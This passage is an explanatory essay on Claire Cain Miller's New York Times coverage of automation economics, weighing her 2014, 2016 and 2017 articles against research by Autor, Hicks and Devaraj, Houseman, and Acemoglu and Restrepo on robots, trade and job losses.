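# Claire Cain Miller's reporting on the economics of automation and AI at work

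## Who Claire Cain Miller is, and the economics she reports

Claire Cain Miller is an American journalist at *The New York Times* who explains research on work, families and technology to general readers. Between 2014 and 2023 she wrote articles on what economists had learned about automation, the use of machines or software to do work that people did before. Most ran in The Upshot, a *Times* section that combines data graphics with analysis of policy, economics and everyday life. Economists write mainly for one another, so many readers first read about the findings in Miller's words.

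Miller joined the *Times* in 2008 and first covered the technology industry, according to Key Step Media's short biography, *Claire Cain Miller*. Wisconsin Public Radio's profile, also titled *Claire Cain Miller*, lists Google, e-commerce and start-ups among the subjects she covered. At The Upshot she turned to gender, families and the future of work. Automation is therefore one of several topics she reports on, and her most recognized work is on another. In 2018 she shared in a Pulitzer Prize for the paper's reporting on workplace sexual harassment. In a 2021 public radio interview, Fresh Air's *Almost A Year Into The Pandemic, Working Moms Feel 'Forgotten,' Journalist Says*, she discussed a *Times* series on mothers during the pandemic. She also draws on some of the same sources across subjects. The economist David Autor appears in her automation reporting, and MIT News notes an article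 in which she used his work to explain why early disadvantage harms boys more than girls.

The Upshot opened in April 2014 with a staff of about fifteen. Its founding editor, David Leonhardt, had been an economics columnist. In Nieman Lab's *Q&A* (2014), he asked whether the paper could give readers some of the knowledge its reporters usually left out of their stories. His welcome note, reported by the journalism institute Poynter, described readers who wanted to understand the news well enough to explain it to friends and colleagues. That aim suits a reporter who starts from a body of research and explains it plainly. It also makes how she phrases uncertainty matter a good deal.

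In a *Times* interview about the technology she uses, which the Deccan Herald republished, Miller said that reporting on data differs little from other reporting, apart from "a little more Excel." It still involves reading, talking to sources and writing. The Upshot's staff also tried to find the best form for each story, such as charts or a layout designed for phones. Asked whether automating cashiers' work would be good or bad, she answered that machines would take over parts of many jobs even where whole occupations survived. Businesses and consumers would often gain, she said, but workers who lost their jobs would need help, and she thought public policy could provide some of it.

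### Jobs, tasks and machines

Her remark about parts of jobs reflects how most labor economists now approach the subject. Autor, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained this approach in a widely read paper, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). He describes a job as a bundle of tasks. A machine usually takes over some of them and leaves the rest, so the effect on the worker depends on what remains.

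Computers can most easily take over routine tasks, meaning those that follow rules explicit enough for a programmer to write down. Examples include bookkeeping calculations, filing records and repeating one physical motion on an assembly line. Many other tasks are hard to automate because people do them without being able to state the rules. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that we know more than we can tell. These tasks cluster at opposite ends of the pay scale. Managers and professionals rely on judgment and persuasion, while cleaners and home health aides rely on dexterity and on adapting to each situation. Routine work is largely in the middle, which has shrunk. Sales, office, production and laboring occupations fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012.

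Economists call the loss of particular jobs or tasks to machines displacement, whether or not new jobs appear elsewhere. A technology can also complement workers by making their remaining tasks more valuable. Autor illustrates this second effect with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product is sound only if every step succeeds. Suppose there are ten steps, nine done by machines and one by a person, and each machine step succeeds 90 percent of the time. All nine machine steps succeed together about 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹), so raising the person's reliability from 90 to 99 percent adds only 3.5 percentage points to the chance of a sound product. If better machines succeed 99 percent of the time at each step, the nine together reach about 91 percent, and the same improvement by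 the person adds 8.2 points, which makes the person's skill more than twice as valuable to the employer.

Two centuries of machinery did not leave most people without work, partly because machines complemented workers and partly because people spent more on other things. Agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2000, yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century. As goods became cheaper, households had money left for other things, including services that were barely mechanized, such as restaurant meals and haircuts. Cars put blacksmiths and stable hands out of work but created customers for roadside motels. People could have taken the gains as leisure instead. Autor calculates that an average worker in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year, but few chose to.

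Autor writes, however, that no economic law guarantees every adult a living, and that if machines did make labor superfluous, the hard problem would be deciding who owned the resulting wealth. The historical claim is also about total employment. A presidential commission that studied the question in the 1960s concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", which means individual workers can still lose their jobs.

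Autor uses the example of bank tellers, taken from research by the economist James Bessen. Cash machines arrived in the United States in the 1970s, and their number grew from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. They do work that used to take up much of a teller's day. Even so, the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. The machines made branches cheaper to run and deregulation allowed banks to expand, so banks opened more branches. Tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Those changes nearly cancel out, since two-thirds as many tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches is 93 percent of the original number. The remaining tellers counted less cash and spent more time selling loans and credit cards.

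Autor warns against treating the case as typical and says the outcome depends on three things. Workers gain if they can do the tasks that the machine makes more valuable; a teller who can only count money is likely to lose out. Their pay rises less if many other people can easily take up the same work. Customers also have to want more of the product as it gets cheaper, or spend the savings on something else that employs people.

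Later figures support the warning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, a page in the US government's guide to occupations, counts 339,200 tellers in 2025, about 38 percent fewer than in 2010. It projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. The bureau's explanation is nearly the reverse of Bessen's. Customers deposit checks by phone, banks close branches, and video kiosks let one teller serve several locations. Teller employment held up only as long as the growth in branches outpaced the labor saved at each one. A reporter writing about tellers in 2010 could have drawn a reassuring lesson that proved wrong by 2025.

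### "As Robots Grow Smarter"

In *As Robots Grow Smarter, American Workers Struggle to Keep Up* (December 2014), Miller wrote that economists had long argued that technology would create as many jobs as it destroyed, but that many were no longer sure. One reason she gave was that machines could now learn, where before they had only followed programmed instructions. The other was that American workers were gaining skills more slowly than in the past, and more slowly than workers in many other countries.

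If machines take over more tasks, workers need new skills to move into the tasks that remain, and a workforce that learns slowly will find the move harder. Miller's example was self-driving vehicles, which might put truck and taxi drivers out of work or free them to do something more productive during the journey. The second outcome required drivers with the skills for a different job. Her example applies the task account, including the way machines can complement workers, which Autor would soon accuse journalists of ignoring.

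Her sources held a wide range of views. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, no longer believed that automation would always create new jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist, thought the challenge was very large but that society could still meet it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was optimistic, citing two centuries of economic growth. Autor said machines would probably never replicate common sense, adaptability and creativity.

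Miller also cited *Robots*, a survey of leading economists by the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center. She reported that 76 percent agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. The panel was much more divided on whether technology was a central reason median wages had stagnated over the previous decade: 33 percent agreed, 20 percent disagreed and 29 percent were uncertain. These figures match the individual votes of the 45 panelists. On employment, 34 agreed and one, Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley, disagreed. On wages, 15 agreed, 9 disagreed and 13 were uncertain.

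The survey's percentages include panelists who gave no opinion or did not answer, and without them agreement on the first statement rises to 89 percent. More importantly, Miller presented the wage question as showing that economists were less confident about the recent past, but the two questions differ in subject as well as period, since one is about the number of jobs and the other about pay. A panelist could consistently believe that automation had never reduced employment and that it had held down wages, and Autor agreed with both statements. He named trade as the other large influence on wages, a subject Miller took up two years later. The Kent Clark Center did not ask its panel whether recent technology was reducing employment or whether future technology would.

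Of Miller's two trends, the one in skills is the weaker explanation for the poor job market of the time. She relied on an international comparison in which older Americans ranked among the most skilled in the world and younger ones ranked nearer the average for rich countries. Autor has evidence for and against her account. Among American men with less than ten years of work experience, college graduates supplied about 40 percent of hours worked in 1975 and almost the same share in 2005, which fits her account. But by 2012 their share had reached 52 percent, and after 2000 the kind of work that graduates usually do grew more slowly than the supply of people qualified to do it, which is the opposite of what a shortage of skills should have produced.

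Summers and Autor made a similar objection in public two months after the article appeared. The Roosevelt Institute's *The One Where Larry Summers Demolished the Robots and Skills Arguments* (2015), a post from a progressive think tank, describes a panel at which they attacked the idea that a new machine age was to blame for the country's economic troubles. "Everyone should take it easy on the robot stuff for a while," the post begins. The account is partisan and rather gleeful, but two of Miller's own sources were resisting an explanation that her article had treated as plausible. Summers was not necessarily contradicting himself, since one can expect machines to eliminate many jobs eventually and still think that weak demand explains a slow recovery from a financial crisis.

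Autor had another reason to doubt that computers were already replacing highly skilled workers. If they were, companies should have been investing heavily in computers, yet investment in information equipment and software was 3.5 percent of GDP in early 2014, a level last seen in 1995. He thought the dot-com collapse and the later financial crisis had caused much of the job market's weakness. Miller had observed that the job market weakened over the same fifteen years that digital technology spread through daily life. Two recessions also fell within that period, so the timing alone cannot separate technology's effects from theirs.

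Her article has held up better on machine learning than Autor's caution has. In 2015 he judged the results of machine learning to be inconsistent and "typically only so-so", and he expected tasks that require flexibility and judgment to remain very hard to automate. His examples of what people do without knowing the rules were breaking an egg, recognizing a bird at a glance, writing a persuasive paragraph and forming a hypothesis. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused*, a post from a Washington research center, objected that at least two of the four were badly chosen, because robots would soon be handling eggs and counting birds. Generative AI can now write a persuasive paragraph. The principle that machines raise the value of the tasks they leave to people does not depend on these examples, but it is less reassuring as those tasks become fewer.

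Miller did not predict the outcome. She wrote that it was deeply uncertain how the old pattern would play out, and that even the people who built and studied the technology did not claim to understand its effects. Slashdot, a technology news site where readers submit and discuss stories, shared the article and claimed in its headline that AI "destroys more jobs than it creates". Supporting that claim would require counting both the jobs lost to AI and the jobs gained, which nobody in Miller's article had done. The headline also left out workers' skills, which were half of her argument and the half that policy could most easily change. Slashdot's summary, directly below the headline, repeated the survey in which 34 economists agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment and one disagreed.

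## December 2016: was it automation or China?

Autor had named trade, alongside technology, as a large influence on American wages. Miller (2016) compared the two in *The long-term jobs killer is not China. It's automation*, published on December 21, 2016, six weeks after Donald Trump won the presidency promising to bring back factory jobs. Trump blamed trade, offshoring and immigration for job losses, but Miller wrote that economists saw automation as the bigger threat.

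The article opens with Sherry Johnson, 56, who lost jobs to machines at a newspaper, on a factory floor, and in inventory and filing. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard labor economist, then says that "over the long haul" automation has mattered much more than trade and that "it's not even close." After citing several pieces of research, Miller offers one sentence of reassurance, that automation "has generally had a happy ending" because it created jobs as it displaced others. Some experts worry that this time could be different, she writes, since men without college degrees had not recovered even as the economy improved. She then describes two more displaced workers, lists policies ranging from retraining to stronger unions, and cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that existing technology could automate 45 percent of paid activities.

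All three workers lost jobs to machines, and nobody in the article describes losing one to imports. Their stories show how losing a job affects a person, but the case that automation was the larger cause of job losses depends on the research.

### The China shock

Economists use the term "China shock" for the job losses that followed the rapid growth of Chinese imports, mainly in the 2000s. Miller put the losses at 2 million to 2.4 million net jobs, citing Autor, his MIT colleague Daron Acemoglu and others. Such studies compare industries or commuting zones (groups of counties where most residents also work) that faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less. The comparison leaves out gains that reach every place alike, such as cheaper goods.

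Miller's figure of 2.4 million lost jobs covers the whole economy. Manufacturing accounts for about 1 million of them, according to MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?* The larger total includes losses that spread through suppliers and weaker local spending.

Estimates of China's share of factory job losses vary widely. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) attributes about a quarter of the decline between 2000 and 2007 to China, but also puts the loss from China at 1.5 million to 2 million jobs. These figures conflict, because manufacturing lost 3.4 million jobs in those years. A quarter of that would be 850,000, while 1.5 million to 2 million would be roughly half. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the same three economists lowered their original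 estimate by 15 percent in a later paper that accounted for automation differently.

### Steel

Miller also looked at the steel industry, which lost 400,000 workers, 75 percent of its workforce, between 1962 and 2005 without a decline in shipments. She attributed this to a new technology, the minimill. A traditional mill makes pig iron from ore in a blast furnace, then turns the iron into steel in a second furnace. A minimill mostly melts scrap in an electric furnace, so it skips the first stage and can be much smaller. Across the industry, output per worker rose from 260 tons in 1960 to 1,100 tons in 2000.

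The research supports most of her summary. In *Reallocation and Technology* (2013), an earlier version of the paper she cited, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker attribute almost half of the industry's productivity growth directly to minimills. About another 30 percent came from competition from minimills, which drove out the less efficient traditional mills. They conclude that neither globalization nor a steady drop in steel consumption was the main reason for the productivity growth and the job losses that came with it.

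However, shipments were about the same only at the start and end of the period. They rose from about $60 billion in 1960 to $100 billion in the early 1970s, then fell to $40 billion a decade later before recovering. Employment fell during the recovery too, which points to technology, but some of the losses coincided with a collapse in sales. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker were also explaining productivity, not estimating how many jobs each cause eliminated, and they say they lacked the data to isolate how imports affected productivity inside individual plants.

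Steel is also an extreme case. Its employment fell by 80 percent between 1972 and 2002, compared with 5 percent in the average manufacturing industry. Steel shows that a new technology can eliminate most of an industry's jobs, but we can't infer from it how many jobs technology eliminated in manufacturing as a whole.

### How Ball State reached 13 percent

Miller's comparison depends heavily on the estimate from Ball State University in Indiana, the only one that divides job losses between trade and productivity for all of manufacturing. Hicks and Devaraj (2015), in *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America*, attributed 13.4 percent of the 5.6 million factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to trade and 87.8 percent to productivity. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because growing domestic demand offset 1.2 percent of the losses.

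They started from an accounting relationship. The number of factory workers a country needs depends on how many manufactured goods its people buy, how many it exports and imports, and how much each worker produces. For changes over time, this gives:

change in jobs = change in domestic purchases + change in exports − change in imports − change in output per worker

Hicks and Devaraj weighted the first three terms, calculated each term by industry, and expressed it as a share of the jobs lost. They also subtracted the change in purchased materials from productivity, because a factory that switches to cheap foreign parts can look more productive than it is.

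To illustrate the productivity term, they calculated that factories in 2010 would have needed 20.9 million workers at 2000 productivity levels, compared with the 12.1 million they actually had. They warned that the gap is not a count of jobs lost to productivity, since consumers would have bought fewer goods without the productivity gains.

Miller's article can seem inconsistent because it says trade destroyed over 2 million jobs but explains only 13 percent of the losses. The 13 percent is about 750,000 factory jobs. Hicks and Devaraj estimate that including the effect on the rest of the economy raises this to 1.6 million, and when they adjust Acemoglu's figure to the same years they get 1.4 million to 1.7 million. They call the match unusually close, but it is less impressive because their estimate covers trade with every country and Acemoglu's covers only imports from China.

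### Why productivity is not the same as automation

Miller attributed the remaining losses to "enhanced productivity because of automation." In *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018), Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, objects that output per worker rises for many reasons besides automation. Her main example is computers. Government statisticians count a better computer as more output. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for a faster model, 100 of the new machines count as 115 of the old ones, even if making them takes just as many workers.

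Hicks and Devaraj calculated that productivity gains removed the need for 3.9 million jobs in computers and electronics, more than five times the number the industry actually lost. Houseman calls this absurd. Miller had written that technological advances hit this industry hardest.

Computers and electronics make up only about 13 percent of manufacturing by value, but they distort the figures for the whole sector. Between 1977 and 2016, factory employment grew more slowly than private employment overall. The usual accounting attributes 85 percent of that difference to faster productivity growth in manufacturing. When Houseman excludes computers, the share falls to 39 percent, which is still substantial but no longer makes productivity the main explanation.

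Offshoring also raises measured productivity, because when a company sends its most labor-intensive work abroad, output per remaining worker rises even without any automation. Houseman describes a large plant that was officially classified as a wood furniture maker but imported all of its wood furniture from China.

Trade sometimes leads to automation. Miller reported that United Technologies would spend $16 million on automation at a Carrier factory in Indiana after agreeing to keep some jobs there instead of moving them to Mexico, and that its chief executive expected this to reduce jobs. In a longer transcript on Econlib, an economics blog, he explains that the company was automating to stay competitive. Trade and automation both contributed to those losses, but an accounting formula has to assign them to one or the other.

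Another objection is that productivity had been rising for decades without reducing the number of factory jobs. City Journal, a conservative magazine that cites Miller's headline, calculates that by Ball State's reasoning, productivity "destroyed" 7 million manufacturing jobs in the 1960s, even though manufacturing employment grew that decade. Campbell (2017) makes the same point about 1987 to 2000 in *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, a blog post named after the report it criticizes. Productivity growth did not speed up after 2000, so it cannot by itself explain why employment suddenly fell. Output growth did change, and a full explanation has to include the reason for that change.

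Hicks defended the estimate in *Debunking Trump on trade*, an interview with the business magazine IB Madison, saying he thought all the economists in the world would recognize the larger role of productivity. At least one economist, Houseman, disagrees. Her paper came out after Miller's article, but Hicks and Devaraj had already cited her earlier warning that the growth in computers might be overstated. They had also written that productivity rose for a variety of reasons, chiefly automation and information technology, but Miller reduced these reasons to automation.

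Research designed to identify causes gives automation a smaller role in the 2000s. In a 2015 paper that Houseman reviews, Autor and two colleagues found that places with many routine manual jobs had no net fall in employment, although the mix of occupations changed. Within manufacturing, automation's effects were largest in the 1980s and much smaller by the 2000s. Autor's comment to Miller that automation had mattered far more "over time" fits this finding, but a reader could easily have applied it to the decade that Trump's voters remembered. Three months after Miller's article, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published their estimate of jobs lost to industrial robots and compared it with the effect of trade.

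### Which years?

Dean Baker, an economist who criticizes economic reporting on his blog Beat the Press, quoted this article's "happy ending" passage in full and replied that trade had mattered more over the previous 20 years. He granted that over a long enough period the impact of automation "certainly swamps the impact of trade."

His argument starts from the trade deficit, then about $460 billion a year. American factories would have to raise output by just under 30 percent to replace those net imports. If that required even 15 percent more workers, manufacturing would gain 1.8 million jobs. ITIF (2017), a report from a technology policy think tank, gives a similar figure of 1.3 million but also assumes faster productivity growth.

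Baker's 1.8 million is enough to show that trade mattered, but not that it mattered more than automation. It is a little over a third of the roughly 5.1 million fall in manufacturing employment between 1997 and 2016, according to *U.S. manufacturing employment and manufacturing trade deficit, 1997–2017*, a data series from EPI, a labor-aligned think tank.

The history of factory employment supports his argument better. In Truthout's *Trade Denialism Continues*, he notes that the United States had 17.3 million factory jobs in 1970 and 17.2 million in 2000, despite three decades of rising productivity. It then lost 3.4 million in seven years, as the trade deficit climbed to nearly 6 percent of GDP. But a growing deficit does not always coincide with job losses. In the EPI data, the manufacturing deficit grew from $413 billion in 2010 to $698 billion in 2017, while manufacturing gained 900,000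 jobs as it recovered from the recession.

The economist Scott Sumner, defending the automation account on Econlib two weeks before Miller's article, chose different years and reached the opposite conclusion. Between 1987 and 2016, manufacturing output rose by 85 percent while employment fell from 17.5 million to 12.3 million. The current account deficit, which consists largely of the trade gap, shrank from 3.19 to 2.26 percent of GDP. Sumner doubts that deficits reduce employment, but even if they did, trade would have caused no net job losses over those years. A sympathetic commenter warned that a skeptic would see cherry-picking because the deficit was already large in 1987. Sumner's output figure also includes computers. Houseman finds that without them, manufacturing output grew by only 45 percent between 1977 and 2016.

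Baker and Miller therefore disagree largely about dates. Martin Wolf, a columnist quoted in DeLong's *Must-Read* (2017), combined the two positions by arguing that the growing trade deficit significantly reduced factory employment in the early 2000s but had almost no effect on the long decline in manufacturing's share of all jobs. Miller's headline includes the words "long-term", and Katz's quotation has the same qualification, but neither specifies a period. "Long-term" also does not easily soften the statement "is not China", because large-scale Chinese competition was fairly recent.

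The choice of period does not fully settle the question, because the Ball State estimate covers 2000 to 2010, half of the period Baker was writing about. Miller did not give the estimate's dates, so readers could not tell that, in an article about the long term, she was also taking a side on the decade when factory employment collapsed, for which her evidence was weakest.

Baker also objected to her suggestion that this time might be different. Men with only a high school degree earned 13 percent less per hour in 2000 than in 1973, so their wage losses were not new. Productivity growth had slowed to about 1 percent a year, the opposite of what one would expect if automation were accelerating.

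In 2025, economists still disagreed about how much of the job loss was due to automation and how much to trade. Analysts at AEI wrote that the decline across rich countries best fits rising productivity, "particularly via automation." Hufbauer and Zhang (2025), in *How Many Manufacturing Jobs Will Trump's Tariffs Create?*, attribute most of the long fall in manufacturing's share of jobs to a third cause, the shift in consumer spending from goods to services. The finding in Robert Lawrence's *Closing the trade deficit would barely raise the share of US manufacturing* (2025) suggests limits to what tariffs can achieve now, but it doesn't establish how many jobs imports eliminated 20 years ago.

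Autor had also told Miller that automation would eventually have eliminated the jobs lost to China. Even if he was right, the speed of the loss mattered. Houseman notes that local economies can recover fairly quickly from modest setbacks, but large setbacks can depress them for decades. Autor and colleagues have since followed individual workers through 2019. In the places most exposed to Chinese imports, job growth outside manufacturing had made up for the lost factory jobs by 2013. But most of the new jobs went to other people, including young adults, women and immigrants, and many paid less. The original factory workers became less likely to leave the area, and few moved to other kinds of work. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their earnings grew more slowly.

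## March 2017: the study that counted jobs lost to robots

The Ball State economists had inferred automation's effect from output per worker, which rises for other reasons too. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Robots and Jobs*, used counts of industrial robots instead. They estimated that each additional robot reduced employment by about six jobs in the surrounding area and by three to 5.6 jobs nationally. Miller (2017) reported the findings in *Evidence that robots are winning the race for American jobs* on March 28, the day after the working paper came out. Critics objected to both the study and her account of it.

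### Counting robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo define an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that runs without an operator and can do several physical tasks, such as welding, painting and packaging. Elevators, textile looms and software fall outside the definition, so the study covers only one kind of automation. Their robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association that surveys robot suppliers. Between 1993 and 2007 the United States added about 120,000 robots, or one for every thousand workers. The car industry used 39 percent of existing robots, far more than any other.

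No data showed how many robots each commuting zone had, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's increase from its mix of industries. For each industry, they multiplied the rise in robots per thousand workers by the share of the zone's workers in that industry, then added up the results. An industry that gained 20 robots per thousand workers and employed a tenth of a zone's workforce would add two robots per thousand to the zone's total. They then compared employment and wages across 722 zones between 1990 and 2007, stopping before the Great Recession.

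A simple comparison could mislead, because a struggling industry might buy robots to cut costs while losing jobs for other reasons. To reduce this risk, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how quickly the same industries adopted robots in nine European countries, where adoption should reflect better technology more than American troubles. A problem common to both continents could still distort the result. They used each zone's industries as they stood in 1970, before robots spread, and controlled for education, race, the size of the manufacturing sector, imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and the share of routine jobs. They also checked the years from 1970 to 1990 and found that employment had not been falling faster in the zones that later gained the most robots.

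A zone with the average increase in robots ended the period with a share of its population in work 0.37 percentage points lower than a zone with no increase, and with wages 0.73 percent lower. The average increase was one robot per thousand workers, or about 0.6 robots per thousand people. A fall of 0.37 points is 3.7 jobs per thousand people, so each robot corresponded to about 6.2 lost jobs. The most robotized manufacturing industries accounted for 0.2 of the 0.37 points. Construction, retail and business services also lost jobs, probably because laid-off workers had less to spend.

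### From one place to the whole country

If a zone with 100,000 workers gains 100 robots, or one per thousand workers, it should end up with about 620 fewer jobs than a similar zone without them. The national loss is probably smaller, because robots make goods cheaper, which leaves buyers elsewhere with more money to spend and creates jobs there.

Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe those gains directly, so they used a model of trade between zones. They assumed that a robot costs about 30 percent less than the workers it replaces, and they took other values, such as how readily customers switch between products from different places, from earlier research. In their preferred version the loss falls only slightly, to 5.6 jobs per robot, or 560 in the example. The result depends mainly on the assumed saving. If robots save only 10 percent, the national loss is about the same as the local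 one, and if they save 50 percent, it is 4.65 jobs per robot.

They also gave an estimate they call "highly conservative", which counts only the jobs lost in the most robotized manufacturing industries and assumes that losses in local shops and other businesses do not carry over to the national total. This gives three jobs per robot, or 300 in the example. Trade between zones explains 0.6 of the gap between 6.2 and 3, and leaving out those other local losses explains 2.6. Multiplying 3 and 5.6 by 120,000 robots gives their national range of 360,000 to 670,000 lost jobs.

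The local and national figures are easy to confuse. *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), a summary by the NBER, which issued the paper, gives the national figure of 5.6 as the loss in a local labor market.

*Robots and Jobs*, as published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020), left the local estimates almost unchanged but cut the national one to 3.3 jobs lost per robot. By then the model included services that people buy only locally and robot profits that reach households across the country. At 3.3 jobs each, 120,000 robots would have eliminated about 400,000 jobs.

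| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Share of people in work | Wages | Jobs lost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, local | −0.37 points | −0.73% | 6.2 |
| 2017, national, preferred | −0.34 points | −0.5% | 5.6 |
| 2017, national, conservative | −0.18 points | −0.25% | 3 |
| 2020, local | −0.39 points | −0.77% | about 6 |
| 2020, national | −0.2 points | −0.42% | 3.3 |

In the later version, Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the car industry's share of local employment explains 67 percent of the variation in robots between zones. They acknowledge that some other setback in car-making towns could therefore affect their estimates, but when they separated carmaking from other industries, robots had similar effects in both groups.

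When Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended the study period to 2014, the local employment effect was 40 percent smaller and the wage effect 40 percent larger. They suggest that some of the lost jobs may have come back as wages fell. They also cite Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, who compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and average wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. Robots still appear to have put some people out of work, but the national total is less certain than the local effect and is probably closer to the bottom of the 2017 range than the top.

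### Miller's account

Miller opened by saying that a year earlier the same two economists had described a future in which humans came out ahead of robots, but that they had now "declared a different winner: the robots."

The two papers conflict less than this suggests. In the theoretical 2016 paper, automation displaces workers, but new kinds of work eventually restore employment and wages. The 2017 study covers 17 years, and Acemoglu and Restrepo note that it leaves out effects that might emerge slowly, including the creation of new kinds of work. Miller did tell readers that the earlier paper was a "conceptual exercise" and that the missing jobs could still appear. She also quoted Restrepo, who still expected jobs in the future, though probably fewer. She reported that he and Acemoglu had become more worried, but neither had said for certain whether new work would eventually make up for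 the lost jobs.

Miller's second paragraph gives the local estimates, up to six jobs lost and wages down by as much as three-fourths of a percent, without saying they are local. The national estimates, three jobs and 0.25 percent, appear about two-thirds of the way through the article. "Up to" indicates an upper limit, but because the headline refers to "American jobs", a reader who stopped early would reasonably take six as the national figure.

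Miller had good reason to start with the local estimate. It is the best-measured part of the study and the one that matters to a town that depends on a car plant. Acemoglu told her that such communities would take "a very long time" to recover even if national employment did. Adding "in the surrounding area" would have made clear that the estimate was local. The unit is also unclear, because she wrote that six jobs were lost for "every robot per thousand workers" when the estimate is six jobs per robot. Taken literally, her sentence could mean that the zone with 100 new robots loses six jobs instead of 620.

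Miller used Detroit as an example to explain why the national effect is smaller. Cheaper cars might create work for steelmakers or taxi operators elsewhere, while people in Detroit would spend less at stores. "Including these factors," she wrote, the loss was three workers. This gets the second factor backwards, since Acemoglu and Restrepo reached three by leaving out the jobs lost at stores. With those jobs included, their estimate was 5.6 workers, which the article never mentions.

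The omission matters because Miller also attributes up to 670,000 lost jobs to robots, a total that assumes 5.6 jobs lost per robot. At three jobs per robot, it would be 360,000. Readers therefore get a rate from the bottom of the national range and a total from the top, with no indication that they come from different calculations. The rate has held up better than the total, since it is close to the 3.3 published in 2020. Miller also described all 670,000 as manufacturing jobs, but the total includes losses in other industries.

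Miller added that the number would rise because the stock of robots was expected to quadruple. In the working paper, quadrupling by 2025 is the more aggressive of two Boston Consulting Group scenarios. In the other, the stock grows less than threefold. Acemoglu and Restrepo described the losses up to 2007 as "limited so far", because the country had relatively few robots. Including that phrase would have balanced the "large and robust negative effects" that Miller quoted from their abstract.

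Miller contrasted the study with a remark by the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, who had said the week before that job displacement by artificial intelligence was 50 to 100 years away. She noted that not all robots use artificial intelligence. Still, the study's data covered factory robots up to 2007 and could not test a forecast about AI.

Much of the article is accurate and unusually specific for a news report. It gives the period studied, the source of the robot counts, the main controls and the working paper's status. It correctly reports that the effect on men's employment was up to twice as large as the effect on women's. It quotes Autor, who called the paper an "exceedingly carefully constructed" first word on its subject but doubted that it was "the last word".

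### Were the losses large, and larger than those from trade?

Two months later, *The zombie robot argument lurches on*, an EPI report by Mishel and Bivens (2017), quoted a full paragraph of Miller's article as an example of misleading coverage. In that paragraph, she wrote that the study "adds to the evidence" that automation had been a bigger long-term threat to blue-collar jobs than trade, and that the results held up after the economists controlled for imports.

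Controlling for imports helps show that robots had an effect separate from trade, but it cannot show which effect was larger. In a footnote, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that Chinese imports reduced the share of people in work by about one percentage point in the average zone, roughly three times the effect of robots. In the 2020 version, the ratio is 2.5. Mishel and Bivens calculate that in the years after 1999, when imports grew fastest, the annual effect of trade with China was about four times that of robots.

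This is their strongest criticism, and the article is at fault. Miller had argued in December that automation was the bigger cause, and she presented the new study as further support when its comparison suggested the opposite. However, the footnote does not settle the longer dispute. The one-point estimate comes from a version of the analysis that splits the period in two, and in the main version the effect of Chinese imports is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The footnote also compares local effects, so it does not show how many jobs either cause eliminated nationally. And robots are only one form of automation, while Miller's claim was about automation in general.

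Mishel and Bivens also argue that the losses were small. Spread over 17 years, 670,000 jobs is about 40,000 a year, which they put at 2 percent of the country's recent annual net job growth. The lower total of 360,000 works out to about 21,000 a year. The arithmetic is sound, and Miller should have included a comparison like this, because few readers know whether 670,000 is a lot. But a small national loss can still be severe where it is concentrated, and Acemoglu and Restrepo both spoke to Miller about those places.

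Acemoglu and Restrepo also included computer use and total capital investment in their analysis, and found that these had either no clear effect on employment or a positive one. Miller left this out and used "robots" and "automation" interchangeably, so a reader could easily have concluded that computers had the same effect as robots.

Mishel and Bivens go further and say the results can reasonably be read as showing that automation, broadly defined, has been good for working-class Americans. That conclusion is too strong, because capital spending is a poor measure of automation. It includes equipment that helps workers as well as equipment that replaces them. Acemoglu and Restrepo say only that robots may differ from other recent technologies, and that their evidence does not prove it.

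Mishel and Bivens also criticize the study itself, accepting its local estimates as high quality but finding the national ones unconvincing. The model assumes full employment in both 1990 and 2007 and wages set only by supply and demand, with no role for unions. If robots mainly displaced union members, wages could fall because workers had lost bargaining power, and the model's explanation would be wrong. Mishel and Bivens concede that more realistic assumptions could make the estimated effect of robots worse. For example, income might shift from workers to robot owners, who save more of it, and the drop in spending would eliminate more jobs.

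The later cut from 5.6 to 3.3 supports their doubts about the national figure, since the local estimates hardly moved and most of the change came from the model. Miller isn't to blame for the model's assumptions, but she could have told readers that the 670,000 came from a model. Her article presents it as the same kind of finding as the local estimates.

Mishel and Bivens's argument from the falling unemployment rate is weaker than it looks, because the official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. They note that the rate fell from 10 percent in late 2009 to under 5 percent in 2017, which they consider hard to reconcile with a surge in joblessness from automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo later estimated that about three-quarters of the additional people without jobs in robot-heavy zones had left the labor force, so the unemployment rate would miss most of them.

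### The productivity puzzle

Baker had already objected to Miller's December article, arguing that slow productivity growth did not fit with accelerating automation. In March, Miller wrote that the study helped explain this mystery, because productivity had been rising faster in manufacturing than elsewhere and the effect was now visible in the employment data.

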